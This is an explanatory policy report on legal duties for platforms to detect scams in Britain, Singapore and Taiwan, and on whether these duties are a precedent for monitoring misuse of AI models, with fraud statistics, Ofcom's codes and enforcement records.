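# Platform duties to detect scams as a precedent for AI misuse monitoring

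## What are scam-detection duties, and why compare them with AI misuse monitoring?

Scam-detection duties are legal obligations on companies whose services connect fraudsters with victims, such as social networks, search engines, messaging services and banks, to look for fraud on those services and act against it. A scam is a deception that gets a person to hand over money or personal data; statutes mostly call it fraud. Since 2023, Britain, the European Union, Singapore and Taiwan have brought such duties into force. Companies that develop AI models face a related problem because some of their customers use the models to run scams. The larger companies now check how customers use their products, which is called misuse monitoring. Whether platform law is a good precedent for this monitoring depends on how much the two businesses have in common.

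### One scam from start to finish

*Hong Kong physiotherapist loses HK$5m in scam involving ‘beautiful assistant’* (Fuller, 2026) describes a fairly typical case that the Hong Kong police published in June 2026. A physiotherapist followed a Facebook advertisement for an "online investment expert" to a WhatsApp chat with the expert's assistant, whose profile showed a professionally dressed woman. She sent daily stock market news and said that other clients were making large profits. The victim then downloaded a trading app, SecuG Pro, which seemed to offer shares below the market price, and paid for them by transferring money to personal bank accounts that the app's "customer service" named. The assistant later begged for more transfers so that she could meet her sales targets. The victim lost HK$5 million, about US$640,000.

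Several companies had a chance to stop this. Meta, which owns Facebook, sold the advertisement. It could have checked who the advertiser was and whether they had permission to sell investments, and it could have reviewed the advertisement and its link before showing them to anyone. Meta also owns WhatsApp, but it had less information there because WhatsApp encrypts messages so that Meta cannot read them. It could still have seen how old the account was, how many strangers it wrote to and whether other users had complained. Whoever distributed the app could have asked for the trading platform's licence. The victim's bank could see a customer sending large sums to private individuals, which is unusual for someone buying shares, and could have held the payments and called the customer. The receiving banks could have asked why personal accounts were taking in such large sums.

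None of them saw the whole scam, though, because Meta couldn't see the payments and the banks couldn't see the chat. A scammer can now use a language model to play the assistant, and the company that supplies the model would see the flattering messages and little else.

### What fraud costs

The FTC, the American consumer-protection agency, describes the same sequence of advertisement, WhatsApp group and fake trading platform, often with a small successful withdrawal along the way to build trust. In 2025, people reported to the agency that they lost $2.1 billion to scams that began on social media, about eight times the 2020 figure, including $1.1 billion to investment scams. Americans reported losing a record $15.9 billion to fraud of every kind that year, according to *'What a fool I was'* (2026), an investigation by the Associated Press and the American public television series Frontline,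 published in Fortune. Most victims never report, so these totals understate the losses, probably by a wide margin. The FTC estimates that the true loss in 2024 was close to $200 billion.

Ofcom's *Fraudulent Advertising Codes Consultation* (2026) gives the usual figure for the economic and social cost of fraud in the UK, £9.2 billion a year. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, took the figure from the Home Office, the interior ministry, but it covers only fraud against individuals in England and Wales in the year to March 2024 (Cornwell and Watkins, 2026, *Economic and social cost of fraud 2023 to 2024*). Of the £9.2 billion, £3.2 billion is money that went to fraudsters. The rest is emotional harm, lost work, health care, policing and what banks spend on defending against fraud. Fraud against businesses adds another £5.2 billion.

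It is harder to say how much of this comes through advertising. Ofcom estimates that between 181,000 and 202,000 people in the UK lose money each year after engaging with a fraudulent advertisement. It ranks advertising second among the ways fraudsters reach people online, behind messages aimed at a particular person. A law that covers only advertisements therefore leaves out the most common route.

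### Six kinds of duty

The obligations that governments have imposed, or could impose, fall into six kinds, listed here roughly from lightest to heaviest. Actual statutes combine several of them.

1. Acting on reports. The company must deal with illegal content once someone has told it about the content. Lawyers call this notice and action. Some laws add trusted flaggers, expert bodies whose reports the company must handle with priority. For fraud the trouble is timing. In a survey by Ofcom, 21% of people who had engaged with a fraudulent advertisement took anything from a few days to more than a month to realise it, and only 43% of those who did realise reported it to anybody.

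2. Assessing risk. The company must work out how criminals could use its service and then act on what it finds. Ofcom's draft code for advertising includes a "fraud indicator assessment", in which a platform studies which features of advertisements and accounts point to fraud on its own service.

3. Verifying customers. The company must check who a customer or advertiser is before giving access. Banks have long done this under rules against money laundering, where the practice has the name "know your customer". With investment advertisements the check can extend to whether the advertiser has a licence.

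4. Detecting proactively. The company must search for fraudulent content or accounts before anyone reports them. This is a large step up, because it means examining people whom nobody has accused of anything. Every detection system also produces some false positives, legitimate items or users that it wrongly marks as fraudulent. EU law forbids governments to go as far as general monitoring, which would oblige a platform to watch everything that all its users do.

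5. Sharing information with authorities. The company must pass on what it knows about suspected criminals, as banks do when they report suspicious transactions. In the Hong Kong case this might have joined the advertisement to the bank accounts. The price is that the state receives data about people who may turn out to be innocent.

6. Compensating victims. The company must pay when a scam gets through. In its strict form this makes effort irrelevant, and it leaves the company free to choose its own methods. American victims have little of the kind to rely on. Of the 58 whom the reporters behind Fortune's article interviewed, one got any money back, and that was through a settlement with her bank.

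Scam-detection duties depend largely on whether the scam appears in paid-for advertising or in user-generated content. An advertiser has a contract and a means of payment, so the platform has a customer to verify, while an ordinary user may have supplied only an email address. Ofcom's draft code covers paid-for advertising, and other rules cover user-generated content.

### From immunity to duties

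For most of the web's history, platforms were not legally responsible for what their users posted. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of other people's words. A more conditional rule for copyright followed in 1998. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) explains that a service avoids liability for its users' copying if it responds quickly when rights owners ask for removal. The EU's E-Commerce Directive of 2000 set a similar rule for illegal material in general, under which a host was not liable for what it stored for users if it removed the illegal material promptly on learning of it. Rules that offer protection in return for meeting stated conditions are called safe harbours.

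The reasoning behind these liability protections was sound enough. A company that risked a lawsuit over every post would delete anything doubtful, including a good deal of lawful speech. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) cites the legal scholar Kendrick's point that strict liability for defamation would also deter true political statements. But a European host was not liable for illegal content it didn't know about, so it had little reason to look for it.

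The directive also provided for removal after notice without specifying how notices should work, and it left cooperation with trusted flaggers voluntary, according to *An Analysis of European Data and AI Regulations for Automotive Organizations* (2024). The Digital Services Act, which the EU adopted in 2022, set the procedure and made priority for trusted flaggers compulsory. It kept the safe harbour but added a duty for the largest services to assess and reduce the risks that their systems create. A company can breach that duty even if it has deleted every post it received complaints about. Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 similarly obliges companies to run "systems and processes" that keep users safe, as Woodhouse (2026) puts it in *The Online Safety Act*, and it covers fraudulent advertisements on the biggest services.

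Advertising had already weakened the old case for immunity, because a platform that sells ads to a scammer is doing business with them. British digital advertising was worth more than £40.5 billion in 2025. The Associated Press and Frontline found that the United States lags behind some other countries in holding banks and social media companies responsible for scams.

### How AI companies sell access

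An AI provider is a company that develops an AI model and offers it to others. In a chat product such as ChatGPT, the provider deals directly with the user. It can also sell access through an API, which lets other companies' software send text to the model and receive text back. The API customer is often a deployer, a business that builds its own product on the model and has end users with whom the provider may never have direct contact. A frontier AI API gives access to one of the most capable models. Some developers instead release open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run without the developer seeing how they are used.

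Misuse monitoring covers the first two arrangements. Providers run automated checks on the model's inputs and outputs, review suspicious accounts and close some of them. How much they can learn depends heavily on how the user reaches the model. If the "beautiful assistant" had been a chat product, the provider would have had the scammer's account and every instruction in it. If the scammer had used a marketing tool that a deployer had built on the API, the provider would have seen a request for a friendly note about the stock market, among many other requests from the same deployer. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes the general problem under the EU's AI Act, where providers of the most powerful models have obligations throughout a model's life but typically cannot see the harms that arise in a particular deployment.

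### The case for the comparison, and the case against

Platforms and AI providers are both private companies that serve enormous numbers of people they know little about, a few of whom are criminals. They can see activity that the police cannot, and they can close an account without asking a court. Both can make mistakes, either by letting a scam through or by shutting out an honest customer.

Several writers have argued for treating the two alike. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, recall that they proposed in 2023 to bring ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act as a search engine, since it was about to gain access to the web. The European Commission has now done so. According to its *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with duties that include assessing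 and reducing the spread of illegal content. *Generative AI as Digital Media* argues that the central dilemma of generative AI, keeping a service useful while limiting its harm to society, mirrors the one in social media regulation. *AI and the EU Digital Markets Act* (2023) argued early on that companies can offer generative AI as a platform service and that EU competition rules for platforms should name it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) makes a related proposal to apply banking's customer checks and suspicious-activity reports to companies that rent out computing power.

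The comparison also gives reason for caution. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) finds that many of the harms of social media moderation recur in generative AI, and notes that researchers have paid less attention to AI systems that block too much than to those that block too little.

These arguments are mostly about search, speech, competition and computing power, so anyone who wants to apply fraud duties to AI has to extend them. The Commission's decision carries the most weight, but it designates ChatGPT only as a search engine. Vermeulen and Lemoine observe that the chat function does not necessarily search the web. They leave open whether the Commission will ever designate that function in its own right, though they think the duty to assess risk may cover it as a "related system". An API that businesses build on is even further from being covered.

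The main objection to the comparison is that a social network hosts communication between people, while an AI model is a tool that writes text for its user. The closest statement of this from a user is in *Europe Has Decided ChatGPT Is a Search Engine* (Hoeijmakers, 2026), a blog post by a web strategist who works with ChatGPT daily but does not use its search feature. Hoeijmakers sees ChatGPT as a place to think, write and organise, and says that designating it a search engine exposes an uneasy mixture of public information service and private workspace. Someone who sees ChatGPT this way will find inspecting prompts closer to reading a notebook than to moderating a forum.

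The same difference can support the opposite conclusion. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026) describes a shift in the debate from seeing platforms as media that connect users to considering that AI tools may themselves be responsible for creating harmful content. A company whose product wrote a scam message has a weaker claim to be a bystander than one whose product only carried it. American law may reflect this, since Section 230 might not protect a company from liability for text its own model wrote.

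For fraud, the most important difference seems to be where the victim is. On Facebook the scammer and the victim both hold accounts, and the victim can press a button to report the scammer. An AI provider's customer is the scammer, and the victim has no idea which model wrote the messages, if any did, so few reports would reach the provider to trigger a duty to act. British law makes a similar distinction, which the government now regards as a gap. According to DCMS's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), the Online Safety Act covers a chatbot that searches the internet or lets users share content, but not one that only generates its own replies for a single user. The ministry opened a consultation on 8 December 2026 about extending the law. Its examples, such as content that encourages suicide, mainly concern what a chatbot produces for its own user,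 not what a user does to a stranger with its help.

Platforms do not always know their customers either, which makes them somewhat more like AI providers. Ofcom distinguishes advertising that a platform sells through its own system, where it can verify the advertiser and see each advertisement before it runs, from advertising that arrives through a chain of intermediaries, where it may be able to do neither. A platform at the end of such a chain is in much the same position as an AI provider behind a deployer. Ofcom considers that the platform still has some control, because it chooses its intermediaries and can give them lists of advertisers to refuse. An AI provider likewise chooses its deployers and writes the terms they sign, though it is much less clear that deployers could help it tell dishonest end users from honest ones.

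## What does British law make platforms do about fraud?

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 gives platforms two sets of duties on fraud. The duties about what users post have applied since March 2025, but those about paid-for advertising do not apply yet because Ofcom is still working on their code of practice. Under both sets, Ofcom has yet to ask platforms to use technology to search for scams, although it has proposed this, or promised to propose it, several times since 2023.

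### The duties on users' posts

The Act covers search engines and services on which users can see what other users post. Platforms must try to stop people from encountering content that amounts to a crime the Act names as a priority offence, whereas with other crimes they mainly have to act once they know about the content. The priority offences include fraud by false representation (roughly, lying to someone for gain), supplying "articles for use in fraud" such as stolen card details, and selling financial services without authorisation. The people behind the Hong Kong "investment expert" would probably have committed at least two of these offences in Britain.

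Every provider starts by assessing its risks. It considers who its users are, what the service lets them do (whether strangers can message one another, for example) and how the business makes money, and then rates the risk of each kind of priority offence. Ofcom recommends some measures only to services where the risk of fraud is medium or high, so a provider has some influence over its own obligations and a reason to underrate that risk.

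According to WiredGov's *Ofcom publishes first post-OSA assessment of the tech sector*, around two-thirds of the early risk assessments that Ofcom reviewed named no individual as responsible for the work, and many gave little evidence for their conclusions. The Act requires every service it covers to complete an illegal-content risk assessment, but 67% had done so in an Ofcom survey of 125 services, according to *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, the law firm Reed Smith's running log of developments. The sample wasn't representative, so the true share could be higher or lower.

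The provider must then take proportionate measures to keep people from encountering fraud, reduce how long it stays up, and remove it swiftly after a report. Which measures are proportionate depends on the risk assessment's findings and the provider's size and capacity. Because these duties concern systems, a platform does not break the law just because a scam got through. To establish a breach, a regulator has to show that the platform's arrangements for stopping scams were inadequate.

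The Act leaves it to Ofcom to describe adequate arrangements in codes of practice. The UK government's *Explanatory memorandum* to a set of amendments says that the steps in a code are not compulsory, and that a provider may do something else if it can show that its alternative works equally well. But section 49(1) treats a provider that takes all the relevant measures in a code as having complied with the corresponding duties. This safe harbour protects companies that follow the regulator's list of measures, whereas the old hosting rules protected companies that responded to complaints. Most lawyers would advise following a code rather than having to justify an alternative, so the measures it omits matter almost as much as those it includes.

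### How a platform decides that a post is fraud

Under section 192 of the Act, a provider needs less certainty to treat content as illegal than a criminal court needs to convict. The provider must treat content as illegal if it has reasonable grounds to infer that every element of an offence is present, including the required state of mind, and no reasonable grounds to infer that a defence would succeed. It must base this judgment on all relevant information that is reasonably available to it.

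Fraud is hard to identify from a post alone because fraud by false representation requires dishonesty and an intention to make a gain or cause a loss. A post offering cheap shares could come from a criminal, an honest salesman or an earlier victim recruiting friends in good faith, and the wording might be the same in all three cases. Most of the useful evidence is outside the post, in the account's age, its other activity, complaints about it and the website the post links to. Ofcom publishes guidance on these judgements, and in July 2026 it proposed an addition about advertisements.

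A provider can also avoid deciding whether a post amounts to an offence by writing terms of service that forbid more than the criminal law does and removing posts that break them. Large platforms mostly work this way. It is quicker for moderators, but it also removes some lawful posts. AI providers similarly close accounts for breaking their usage policies and don't have to decide whether anyone committed an offence.

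### What the codes in force say about fraud

Most of the measures in the March 2025 codes apply to all kinds of illegal content. Services should review suspected illegal content, remove it swiftly if they confirm it is illegal, and run a workable complaints system. Large or risky services should also set targets for their moderators, train them and decide which cases to handle first.

British law places very few duties on platforms that are specific to fraud. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications opened consultation on updated draft Illegal Content Codes* describes measure ICU D14, under which large services at medium or high risk of fraud set up a dedicated reporting channel for trusted flaggers such as law enforcement and regulators. Under the codes, these services should also have clear policies for verification badges, including paid ones, because a badge can make an impostor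 look genuine.

The reporting channel should help, since a police fraud unit can report a hundred linked accounts at once with an explanation, which a victim can't. But the channel still depends on somebody outside the platform noticing the scam.

### Detection, proposed and postponed

Ofcom's first draft codes, published in November 2023, went further. Large services at medium or high risk of fraud were to run an automated keyword search for posts offering articles for use in fraud, and to consider the matches for review under their normal moderation policies. This might have caught some posts selling stolen bank details, though sellers could have evaded the search by changing the spelling of keywords. It would have done little about investment scams, which use the vocabulary of ordinary finance.

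Ofcom dropped the measure from its *Draft Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2025), the version it sent to the Secretary of State on 16 December 2024. In the accompanying explanation, *Volume 2 Service design and user choice*, Ofcom's decisions on automated detection mainly concern tools for finding child sexual abuse material. Ofcom also announces a further consultation on automated moderation for the following spring.

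That consultation opened on 30 June 2025. The proposals in Ofcom's *Online Safety* (2025) included automated tools to detect fraud and illegal suicide content, a much wider aim than finding keywords for stolen goods. The consumer organisation Which? (2025) largely supported the fraud proposals but wanted platforms to scan all existing content as well as new posts.

The decisions Ofcom announced on 16 November 2026 were mostly about protecting children. Ofcom now recommends that certain services use technology that can recognise previously unidentified child abuse images. It also extends hash matching, which compares files with a database of digital fingerprints of known illegal material, to terrorism content. The decisions do not include fraud detection, but Ofcom says it will consult in spring 2027 on technology capable of detecting "a broader range of harms". The one new measure that clearly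 applies to scammers is a recommendation that services apply sanctions to UK users who share illegal content, which only works on scammers the platform has already found.

Ofcom's consultation on detecting scam advertisements has also been delayed. In July 2026 Ofcom said it would consult in the autumn, once it had settled its general approach to proactive technology in the November statement. But in that statement Ofcom postponed most of the approach, and on 28 November its *Online fraud* page listed no consultation on detecting scam advertisements. Ofcom could still publish one before the end of the year, though it would make more sense to combine it with the spring consultation.

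Ofcom took more than sixteen months to decide on the June 2025 proposals. At the same pace, a consultation in spring 2027 would produce a decision in the second half of 2028, nearly five years after the keyword proposal, and Parliament would then have to consider the new code. Some of the delay is understandable, because child abuse images are illegal whatever the context, so recognising one is nearly enough to establish that it is illegal, whereas a post flagged as a possible scam may come from an honest seller.

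Because of section 49(1) of the Online Safety Act, a platform can count as complying with its fraud duties on users' posts without running any automated search for fraud. The UK government's *Final Statement of Strategic Priorities for Online Safety* nonetheless describes the Act as requiring platforms to "proactively identify and remove illegal content", and names fraud as an example. Many large platforms do run automated searches for fraud, for their own reasons and to their own standards. When Ofcom does recommend such searches, its recommendations will not cover private messages, because the Act restricts what Ofcom can recommend for them.

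### Separate duties for advertisements

Sections 38 to 40 of the Act deal with fraudulent advertising and apply only to the largest services, all of which have at least 7 million monthly users in the UK. These services fall into Category 1, for the biggest social networks, and Category 2A, for search engines. Trethowans' *Online Safety and Digital Regulation in Action* lists Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X in Category 1.

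Under the definition Ofcom sets out, a fraudulent advertisement is one that someone pays the provider to show, in money or otherwise. A contract between the provider and whoever places the advertisement must determine where it appears, though accepting the platform's standard terms is enough to form one. The advertisement must also amount to one of the offences in section 40, which include general fraud, financial services offences and misleading statements about financial markets. On social networks, it must not be user-generated content. If a scammer pays an influencer to praise a fake trading app, the influencer's video is not a paid-for advertisement, because the platform receives nothing for it. The duties on users' posts apply to the video instead.

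The duties on fraudulent advertisements closely resemble those on posts. Platforms must have proportionate systems designed to prevent people from encountering fraudulent advertisements, limit how long the advertisements stay up and take them down swiftly once the platform learns of them. For advertisements, what counts as proportionate depends mainly on how severe the harm could be and how much control the platform has over where they appear.

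On a search engine, the page that opens when someone clicks an advertisement counts as part of the advertisement, but nothing beyond that page does. A social network can take the destination into account when it judges an advertisement. Many scam advertisements are unremarkable in themselves, and the deception comes later. In the Hong Kong case, most of it took place in a WhatsApp chat.

Ofcom's case for strict rules on fraudulent advertising is economic. Victims bear the cost of a scam advertisement while the platform collects the fee. Fewer scams generally mean fewer advertisements and less revenue, and checks on advertisers slow down sales. Competition does little to correct this, because Google and Meta account for most search and display advertising in the UK. Ofcom suspects that the industry works harder to prevent "ad fraud", such as fake clicks, because advertisers lose money from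 it. Lucy Rigby, a Treasury minister, backed Ofcom's proposals on 1 December 2026. According to Anadolu Agency's *UK backs tougher rules to make tech firms tackle online financial scams*, she said that people would expect a television channel or newspaper to pull a scam advertisement at once, and that the measures would stop social media from becoming a "scammer's paradise".

Until the duties apply, Ofcom can do little for people who complain about scam advertisements. Ofcom's letter *Martin Lewis pop up on YouTube*, whose title refers to a money expert whose image scammers often use, explained that its rules on other fraud were in force but that it was still preparing to consult on advertising. In the meantime, the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), the industry's self-regulator, sends platforms alerts about scam advertisements under a voluntary scheme. ASA's *A year in scams* reports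 that in 2025 platforms confirmed removal within 48 hours for 96% of alerts, up from 70% in 2024. That is a good response rate, but it applies only to advertisements that somebody has reported, and an advertisement can reach many people in 48 hours.

### The draft code of July 2026

On 10 July 2026 Ofcom proposed nearly 40 measures for the companies with these duties. A scammer trying to advertise a fake investment on Facebook would encounter most of them.

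The scammer would need an advertising account. Facebook would check that the person opening it worked for the business they claimed to represent, and would look for signs that the account was likely to be used for fraud. Since the advertisement is for an investment, Facebook would also check that the advertiser was legally allowed to promote it, for example through registration with the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British finance. Stronger security would make it harder for the scammer to take over an honest firm's account instead.

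Platforms would next have to review the advertisement itself. Ofcom's *Volume 4 Moderation* accepts that people, automated systems or both may do this. Platforms would need internal policies, performance targets and enough trained staff. If the advertisement got through, ordinary users could complain about it, and expert bodies such as the police would have their own reporting channel. Wiggin's *Fraudulent advertising Ofcom consults on new rules under Online Safety Act*, a law firm's summary, also mentions a public "ad library", in which these bodies and others could look for fraudulent advertisements that no user has reported. Facebook would then ban the advertiser and try to prevent a return under another name. The advertiser could appeal against the decision.

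Each platform would use the findings of its fraud indicator assessment to decide where to apply the other measures, and its most senior governing body would have to oversee compliance. Ofcom is probably right to let the indicators differ between services, because scammers adapt to each one. But this will make it hard for outsiders to judge whether a platform chose good indicators.

The check on financial advertisers looks like the strongest measure, because the platform can consult an official register and does not have to judge anyone's honesty. It would have seriously hindered the Hong Kong advertisement. But a scammer can advertise a free stock-market newsletter and bring up the investment later in a private chat, and an online shop that takes money for goods it never sends needs no licence.

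Ofcom says no major platform has all of these measures in place. It admits that the package could be expensive but considers it worthwhile. PPC Land's *Ofcom proposes scam ad code*, a trade-press report, cites a consultation figure of more than £200 million a year for British losses to scam advertisements.

### Testing tools that write advertisements

One of the draft measures, F1, is directly about AI. Large platforms now offer advertisers tools that generate text, images, audio or video, and Ofcom thinks generative AI has made fraudulent advertisements much cheaper and easier to produce. As PPC Land describes the measure, a platform that offers such a tool to its account holders would have to test whether and how someone could use it to make fraudulent advertisements, and then deal with the weaknesses it found.

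Some weaknesses are easy to test for. A tester can ask the tool for a video of a famous person recommending a share, or for a claim that a firm is officially authorised, and see whether the tool complies. Tests like this would miss other frauds, such as a shop that never intends to deliver, because both its request and the resulting advertisement look the same as an honest shop's.

The measure is also narrow. It would apply only to tools that a platform with advertising duties gives its own advertisers, so a scammer whose request is refused by one of these tools could write the same advertisement with a general chatbot and upload it. The platform would still have a chance to catch the advertisement, because it also reviews advertisements before or after publication. A company that only sells access to a model has no such chance, because the finished text goes to another service. The measure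 would require platforms to test and fix their tools, but it would not require anyone to monitor how advertisers use them from day to day. A duty to test and fix a product is easier to specify than a duty to monitor misuse.

### The timetable

Ofcom has been slow to implement the advertising duties, and ministers have complained. In November 2025 it announced that it would make final decisions on the additional duties for the biggest services, including those on advertising, by mid-2027. Biometric Update's *Ofcom implementation delays trigger pressure from DSIT pushback from Wikipedia* quotes a letter to Ofcom from Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, expressing her "deep disappointment". Which? called the July 2026 proposals a significant step but said the timetable left consumers unprotected until 2027 at the earliest.

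The consultation closed on 2 October 2026. The government's support on 1 December did not change the dates, and Business Quarter's *Technology platforms face renewed fraud scrutiny* (2026) still gives mid-2027 as the latest date for a final statement. Parliament must then consider the code. The codes on illegal content came into force three months after Ofcom submitted them, so if Ofcom takes until mid-2027, the advertising code is unlikely to apply before autumn 2027, four years after the Act became law.

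### Enforcement so far

Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, for breaching the Act. It has used its powers quite often, but apparently not yet against fraud. By early December 2025 it had opened investigations into 92 services and issued three fines, according to MLex's *Tech platforms' online safety risk mitigation examined in UK watchdog's report* (2025). In 2026 it fined the file-sharing service Im.ge £20,000 for not complying with two formal information requests (Ofcom, *Online safety industry bulletin March 2026*, 2026). In September it fined the pornography site Xgroovy £730,000, mostly for inadequate age checks. The cases in Reed Smith's log between late August and the end of October 2026 concern age checks, intimate images and child abuse material, not fraud.

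There are probably several reasons for this. Ofcom chose to put children's safety first. An adult site without age checks is also an easy case to prove, because an investigator can just visit it. Showing that a social network's whole system for handling fraud is disproportionately weak would take a long inquiry and the company's internal data. The safe harbour makes a fraud case harder still, because the codes require so little on fraud that a large platform can easily follow them. The advertising duties, which would expose the biggest companies most, are not yet in force.

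Ofcom may have pressed platforms over fraud privately, without opening formal cases, but if so there is no public result to judge. It sometimes settles matters this way. In 2026, for example, Mega's file-sharing service Transfer.it introduced hash matching after Ofcom raised concerns, and Ofcom took no further action.

Ofcom does pursue companies over scams using powers outside the Online Safety Act. For example, on 24 September 2026 it opened investigations into two telecoms companies, Vonage and Voxbone, over concerns that people were misusing phone numbers they held, including for scams (Ofcom, 2026).

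## Did orders to take specific measures reduce scams in Singapore and Taiwan?

Singapore and Taiwan have gone further than Britain by ordering named platforms to take specific measures by a set date. The kinds of scam advertisement that the orders targeted became rarer, but it is much less certain that people lost less money as a result. In both places, some of the scamming moved to where the orders did not apply.

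### How Singapore's directives work

Singapore's Online Criminal Harms Act, passed in July 2023, gives an office within the police power over online services that criminals use. The office can issue codes of practice for a whole class of services, as it first did in June 2024, or send a single company an implementation directive. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Issuance of Implementation Directive to Meta Under the Online Criminal Harms Act* (2025), a directive can demand "any system, process or measure" that the office considers necessary or expedient for dealing with an offence the Act lists. The office can therefore demand measures that it doesn't consider strictly necessary. A British platform may depart from a code if it has an equally good alternative, but a company that disobeys a directive in Singapore without a reasonable excuse commits a crime. The fine is up to S$1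 million, plus up to S$100,000 for each day the offence continues after conviction.

Meta received the first directive on 24 September 2025. Over the previous year, the police had disrupted about 2,000 advertisements and accounts on Facebook that used the names or faces of senior office-holders. Reported cases of scammers posing as officials, through any channel, had nearly tripled in the first half of 2025 (Malay Mail, 2025). Meta had six days to strengthen facial recognition in Singapore and prioritise reports from users there. The facial recognition system compares faces in advertisements and profiles with reference pictures of the people it protects. It can catch a fake video of a minister before anyone reports it, but only if it has a reference picture of that minister.

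The police had a good reason to prescribe a method instead of just asking Meta to enforce its own rules. In autumn 2024 they had given the company 146 examples of scams aimed at people in Singapore, and Meta's staff concluded that only 23% broke its policies. Reuters found this in internal documents, and its articles are reproduced on the Pulitzer Prizes website. The other examples included offers of fake concert tickets and job advertisements from people pretending to represent large technology companies. Meta's staff thought these broke the spirit of the policy but not the letter.

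### Other faces, then no faces

Four months after the directive, the Ministry of Home Affairs (2026) said that fewer scams on Facebook were impersonating the listed office-holders, but gave no figure. It also said that scammers had "pivoted" to impersonating people not on the list. A wider directive of 27 January 2026 therefore gave Meta until the end of that month to protect the remaining office-holders, and until the end of February to protect anyone the police considered at high risk, including people who had already been the subject of a police report. Meta also had to extend facial recognition to "notable" Facebook users in Singapore by 30 June.

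This looks like a real but narrow success. Scammers lose little by impersonating a different minister, though the remaining faces become less persuasive as the list grows. They can also impersonate organisations instead of people. In the first half of 2026, the police noticed investment scammers posing as the National University of Singapore and the broker Moomoo in advertisements that offered free investment tips and led to WhatsApp groups. The police do not link these scams to the directives, but facial recognition would not catch them.

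The police used the same power against Apple and Google in November 2025. The companies had to block or filter messages from accounts imitating "gov.sg", the government's official sender name, and make unknown senders' profile names less prominent (Digital Policy Alert, *Police Force issued implementation directives requiring Apple and Google prevent spoofing*). Police still see phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords or card details) over Apple's iMessage, but the senders they describe pose as courier companies.

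It is unclear whether Meta fully complied. It had to submit its documents by 31 October 2025, and a senior officer said early in 2026 that the police were still assessing them, according to the press report *Criminal cybercontent* (2026). The government has since proposed raising the maximum penalty to S$10 million.

### What happened to losses in Singapore

The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) reports that scam cases fell by 14.4% in the first half of 2026 from a year earlier, and losses fell by 17.9% to S$410.6 million. The police list the directives among the reasons for the decline. However, cases had already fallen by 26% in the first half of 2025, before any directive existed, according to ScamShield's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025* (2025). They fell by 27.6% over the whole year, according to The Online Citizen's *Scam cases in Singapore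 fall 27.6 per cent in first recorded decrease* (2026). The decline has slowed since the directives began, so the national totals cannot show that the directives worked.

Figures for how scammers first reached their victims are more useful.

| First contact | Cases, Jan–June 2025 | Cases, Jan–June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | 5,883 | 4,488 | −23.7% |
| Messaging platforms | 4,731 | 4,636 | −2.0% |
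| Phone calls | 3,206 | 1,631 | −49.1% |
| Online shopping platforms | 1,857 | 1,890 | +1.8% |
| All scam cases | 19,644 | 16,821 | −14.4% |

Scam cases that began on Facebook fell by 35.9%, compared with 16.2% for TikTok and 10.3% for Instagram. The directives to Meta covered only Facebook, so this gap is the best statistical evidence that they had an effect. The evidence is still weak, because the directives dealt only with impersonation and the police count includes every kind of scam on Facebook.

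Phone scams account for an even larger part of the fall in losses, and the directives to Meta did not cover phone calls. Losses to people posing as government officials fell by about S$42 million, nearly half of the total reduction. In 94% of these cases, a caller first posed as an employee of a bank, another financial firm or a telecoms company, then handed the victim over to a supposed official. Telecoms companies blocked more than 70 million potential scam calls in the first half of 2026. Losses to investment scams, which often begin with an advertisement, fell by only 5.1%, to S$169.8 million.

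Other anti-scam measures took effect over the same period. Banks began to hold or block transfers that would drain large accounts, the government restricted people who had lent their bank accounts to scammers, and from the end of 2025 courts could sentence scammers to caning. The police accept that several factors contributed.

Even the size of the fall depends on which 2025 figure is used. The police first put losses for the first half of 2025 at S$456.4 million, then raised the figure to S$500.2 million after reclassifying cases (Chua 2026, *Over $410m lost to scams in first half of 2026*). Losses in the first half of 2026 were 10% below the original figure. The 2026 figure may also rise if the police reclassify cases.

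Counts of removals are even less reliable as a measure of success. On 22 September 2026 the Singapore Police Force (2026) announced that sharing information with Meta had led to action against nearly 3.8 million scam-linked accounts, pages and other "entities" that year. Its August brief had said that sharing information with platforms, including Meta, had disrupted just over 30,800 accounts and pieces of content. Scams can hardly have grown a hundredfold in a month, so most of the difference must come from what the police shared or how they and Meta counted.

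### From faces to advertisers

In August 2026 the police turned to advertisers with a new code for social media platforms. According to Chee (2026), in *Social media platforms must verify advertisers’ identities under new Singapore code*, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok must check advertisers' identities against government-issued records by 31 January 2027. They must also refuse financial advertisements from firms without a Singapore licence and look for links that hide their real destination. Another new code covers messaging services such as WhatsApp and Telegram, which must, for example, ask users before an unknown contact adds them to a group.

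The police justify the codes by citing the results of the 2024 ones, after which scam cases on online services fell by 37% between 2024 and 2025. Scams overall fell by less, which suggests the codes had some effect, although the older codes had already applied for half of 2024. But on Carousell, a marketplace covered by the e-commerce code, cases rose by 17.1% in the first half of 2026, making it the only designated service with an increase. Part of the reason seems to be Pokémon card scams, in which sellers take a deposit for cards they promise to deliver months later. Checking a seller's identity does not show whether the cards exist, and buyers find out only when nothing arrives.

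Scam advertisements continued to appear while the new code was being prepared. The Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Phishing Scams Involving Fraudulent Social Media Advertisements* (2026) reports at least 246 cases since July that began with advertisements on platforms such as Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, with losses of at least S$1.4 million.

### Taiwan verifies every advertiser

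Taiwan required platforms to verify all advertisers earlier, after being disappointed by a narrower rule. In 2023, after a sharp rise in advertisements for investment scams, it passed a law requiring platforms to verify anyone advertising financial products. Its regulators also wanted Meta to respond to reports of fraud within 24 hours. Meta asked for more time and got it, but the regulators remained dissatisfied, according to a Reuters investigation republished by the insurance trade journal Carrier Management. Scammers could also avoid the verification rule, like Ofcom's proposed check on financial advertisers, by leaving investments out of their advertisements.

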